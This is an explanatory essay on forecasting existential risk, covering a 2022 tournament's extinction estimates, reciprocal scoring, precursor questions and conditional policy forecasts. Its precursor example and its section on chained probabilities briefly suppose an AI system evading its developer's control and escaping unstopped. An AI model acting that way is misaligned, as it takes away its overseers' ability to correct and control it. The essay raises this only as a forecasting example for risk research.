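The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, which produced the Olympiad forecasts, also asked about human extinction. It ran from June to October 2022, and its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They first forecast alone. The organisers then put them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and later merged these groups so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other and forecast again (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023).

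The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on questions that settle by 2024 and 2030. For longer-range questions, they tested bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' forecasts.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

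Forecasts varied widely around the median within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. In a comment on the announcement, one participant recalled that a single pandemic forecast had taken about 90 minutes and that other people's comments often took more than a week to arrive. Another doubted that written comment threads could settle questions this complicated.

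The two groups differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts' 3% is therefore the view of those who chose to spend months on this, and other AI researchers may think differently.

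How the organisers asked the question may matter even more. titotal cites a survey in which the institute put similar questions to 912 college graduates. Asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute showed them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since experts had mostly formed views already and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But a much smaller effect could still be larger than the eightfold gap between 3% and 0.38%.

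### What happened on the first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and that both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule either.

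The simple rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Such rules don't help forecast extinction, because predicting "no change" always gives it a probability of zero.

Experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall but made opposite errors on different subjects. On three tests of language models, experts gave the actual results probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44%, while superforecasters gave them 9%, 7% and 20%. Superforecasters also gave a lower chance that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, which it did. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios favours the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results depended on the pace of AI progress, so the evidence is closer to that from a single question, which favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

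Superforecasters were closer than experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, but experts did so by more. The experts may have expected faster change in general, which would explain why they were closer on AI, where change was fast, and further off on climate technology.

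The institute also found that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-term risks. This weakens the common argument for believing the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is that accurate forecasters give low risks. It also weakens the common argument for believing the higher figures, which is that the people who underestimated AI are the ones who dismiss its dangers.

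The lack of a clear correlation between accuracy and beliefs about risk doesn't show that every view of the risk is equally credible. With 169 people, chance alone can produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Accuracy on 38 questions, many of which share causes, is also a noisy measure of skill. If luck accounts for 70% of the variance in participants' scores, a true correlation of 0.25 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear as about 0.14, which a study of this size would often miss. Even a clear correlation would help in judging forecasts for 2100 only if skill on one- and two-year questions carries over to questions about that date.

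Questions that settle in 2030 will give a somewhat longer test. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will affirm by then that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. As is usual with unlikely events, a "yes" would favour the experts much more strongly (9 to 1) than a "no" would favour the superforecasters (1.09 to 1).

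### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasts of extinction have a problem with incentives as well as with evidence. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a manager who asks an adviser for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. A bankrupt firm can't pay, so the adviser should say zero. To see why, suppose the adviser believes the chance is q, states p, and receives a bonus of 1 − p² if the firm survives and nothing if it fails. The expected bonus is

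(1 − q)(1 − p²)

This is highest at p = 0, whatever the adviser believes. A Brier score that people can collect only if humanity survives would also reward forecasting p = 0.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying forecasters for predicting one another instead. The method has four steps:

1. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them at random into two separate teams.
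2. Everyone answers the question, which might be how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years.
3. The organiser finds each team's median answer.
4. Each forecaster receives a prize that grows as their own answer gets closer to the other team's median.

Forecasters learn their scores within days. The method encourages honesty if each forecaster expects the other team to be skilled and to work hard, because the forecaster's own careful estimate is then the best guess at what the other team will say.

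Rewarding forecasters for guessing what others will say can also reward laziness. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero, all take 100 million from a quick search, or all build a model and say 500 million. Once they agree on any answer, nobody gains by changing. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always builds the model, they can win only by saying 500 million, so they have to build it too.

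Private knowledge causes another difficulty. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language has an incentive to ignore it if the other team won't know of it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But anyone who finds it must still persuade about half the team to move the median.

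Karger and colleagues tested the method by asking 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of June 2021, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told one group that the Brier score would decide who won a bonus, and a second group that the bonus would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters. The third group, the control, entered a random draw. The error column uses a standard scale on which lower is better.

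| Group | People | Median error | Median time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as Brier scoring on people's central estimates, and both did clearly better than the control. On a second measure, which also counted the low and high ends of each person's range, Brier scoring did better, −0.61 to −0.51, a gap that chance would produce about 3% of the time. Reciprocal scoring's small disadvantage here matters for catastrophes because they lie at the ends of the range.

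Lehmann points out that the experiment tested an easier task than the proposed method involves. The participants were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, who they had good reason to think were more accurate than themselves, and the researchers scored those superforecasters against real outcomes. Two equally skilled teams predicting each other may behave differently, and skilled people may be better at colluding. In a second study, two teams of a dozen experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 pandemic policies would affect American deaths. Their answers were fairly similar, but nobody could check them because most of the policies never took effect nationwide.

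Lehmann reviewed more than 25 such methods, found the evidence for them sparse and weak, and doesn't yet recommend using them. In an experiment on a simpler relative of reciprocal scoring, players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more than truthful ones, and people paid a fixed wage were more truthful.

### When everyone shares an error

Reciprocal scoring can't detect a mistake that both teams make. Suppose the true risk of some disaster is 5%, and everyone on both teams has read the same influential report, which has an estimate of 1%. Both medians will be 1%, and everyone who says 1% will get a perfect score. Someone with a good reason to say 5% will score worse. Adding forecasters doesn't help, for the same reason that adding states doesn't remove a national polling error.

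The tournament shows how this could happen with AI. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 10% to the four AI results, and experts gave 25%. If the organisers had scored experts on those questions by how well they matched the superforecasters, the experts would have lost marks for being closer to what happened.

The same caution applies to the tournament's finding that participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction from every cause. This could mean that people with good judgment see less danger. But the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, so they would have scored badly at predicting others' forecasts even if they were right about AI.

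Narayanan and Kapoor add that the tournament's published medians may distort later ones. A forecaster paid to predict other forecasters' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI can now start from 3% or 0.38% and adjust a little, so the estimates would converge even if no one learned anything new about AI.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, concede that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". They propose a remedy called shadowing. For each question that will eventually settle, forecasters predict both the event and the other team's median forecast. The organiser scores the median prediction at once (the reciprocal score) and the event prediction when the event settles, then compares the two scores. If people who predict the other team well in 2022 also predict events well in 2024 and 2030, reciprocal scores deserve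 some trust over longer periods. The comparison could measure how quickly this link weakens with time, though it could never test forecasts of extinction itself.

### Scoring events that would come first

Another approach is to score forecasts of precursors, which are observable events that would make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose A thinks the risk that AI will cause human extinction this century is 20%, and B thinks it is 1%. Both also forecast whether, under a precise definition, an AI system will evade its developer's control for at least a week before 2030.

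| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the precursor | 50% | 10% |
| Risk of extinction if it happens | 35% | 5% |
| Risk of extinction if it doesn't | 5% | 0.56% |
| Overall risk of extinction | 20% | 1% |

A reader who trusts A and B equally starts with a 10.5% estimate of extinction, the average of 20% and 1%. If the precursor happens, the evidence favours A by 5 to 1. The reader then gives A a weight of 83% and B a weight of 17%, and the weighted average of A's new estimate of 35% and B's of 5% is 30%. If the precursor doesn't happen, the evidence favours B by 1.8 to 1 and the reader's estimate falls to about 2%. One observable event can therefore change the reader's estimate a lot without anybody scoring a forecast of extinction. The 35% and 5% are still untested, however, and if A and B are both wrong about how dangerous the precursor is, the reader's estimate will be wrong too.

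The method also fails if A and B agree about the precursor. This seems to have happened in the tournament, where the participants most and least worried about AI gave similar answers on 45 shorter-range questions. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose a measure for finding useful precursors. Forecasters estimate the risk of a catastrophe X twice, once assuming that event A happens and once assuming that it doesn't. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the measure is

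evidence ratio = |average risk if A − average risk if not A| / average spread

where the spread is the standard deviation of the forecasters' estimates, averaged over the two cases. Suppose three forecasters give X a risk of 8%, 10% and 12% if A happens, and 1%, 2% and 3% if it doesn't. The averages differ by 8 points, the standard deviations are 2 points and 1 point, and the ratio is 8/1.5, or 5.3. A question about whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series would score close to zero, because the answer shouldn't change anyone's estimate of X.

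A useful precursor needs a reasonable chance of happening as well as a high ratio. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of a wider nuclear war, but Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give it as an example of a very unlikely event, so a question about it would almost never resolve "yes". They put the chance of naval skirmishes in the South China Sea at 1% to 10%, which makes them easier to learn from, although each would change the risk only slightly. The ratio also measures only what forecasters think they would learn. A group that shares a false theory of how catastrophes begin will confidently choose the wrong precursors.

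Multiplying probabilities along a long chain of precursors can also make a forecast too low. In August 2015 Nate Silver estimated that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. As titotal recounts, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who survives the early stages has shown strength that makes the later ones easier, so the probabilities should rise along the chain. If they were 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 90%, for example, the product would be 13%.

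The same mistake can make an AI catastrophe look too unlikely. If a forecaster multiplies the chances that companies build a dangerous system, that it escapes and that nobody stops it, each probability has to assume the earlier steps have happened. If people are careless enough to let the system escape, they may also be bad at stopping it.

### Conditional forecasts and policy

Governments mostly want to know how much a policy would reduce the risk. Karger and colleagues warn that comparing forecasts of the probability of a catastrophe with and without the policy can give a badly misleading answer. In their example, forecasters might expect more Covid deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying.

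The same thing could happen with a pause in AI development. Suppose a pause would halve the risk in every case, but that governments are much more likely to agree to one when the situation is already alarming.

| Situation | Chance of it | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause | Chance that governments pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 80% | 1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Alarming | 20% | 20% | 10% | 80% |

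A forecaster who knows all this will correctly answer that the risk is about 8% if governments pause and about 2% if they don't, so the pause seems to quadruple the risk. Karger and colleagues suggest asking instead what would happen if the policy began immediately, with everything else unchanged. The answers are then 2.4% with a pause and 4.8% without one, which shows that the pause actually halves the risk.

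The better question is harder to score. If governments don't pause immediately, nobody can observe what a pause would have done, so the organiser must either use reciprocal scoring or leave the forecast unscored. With the obvious question, the organiser can at least score the forecast for whichever condition occurs and annul the other.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised another difficulty. Forecasters can estimate how much the climate would warm if nobody cut emissions, but it is unclear what AI would look like if nobody worked on safety, because companies would still need their products to follow instructions in order to sell them. A question writer can avoid this problem by comparing two specific policies, such as a rule that outside experts must test each new model before release and a rule that companies must run the tests themselves.
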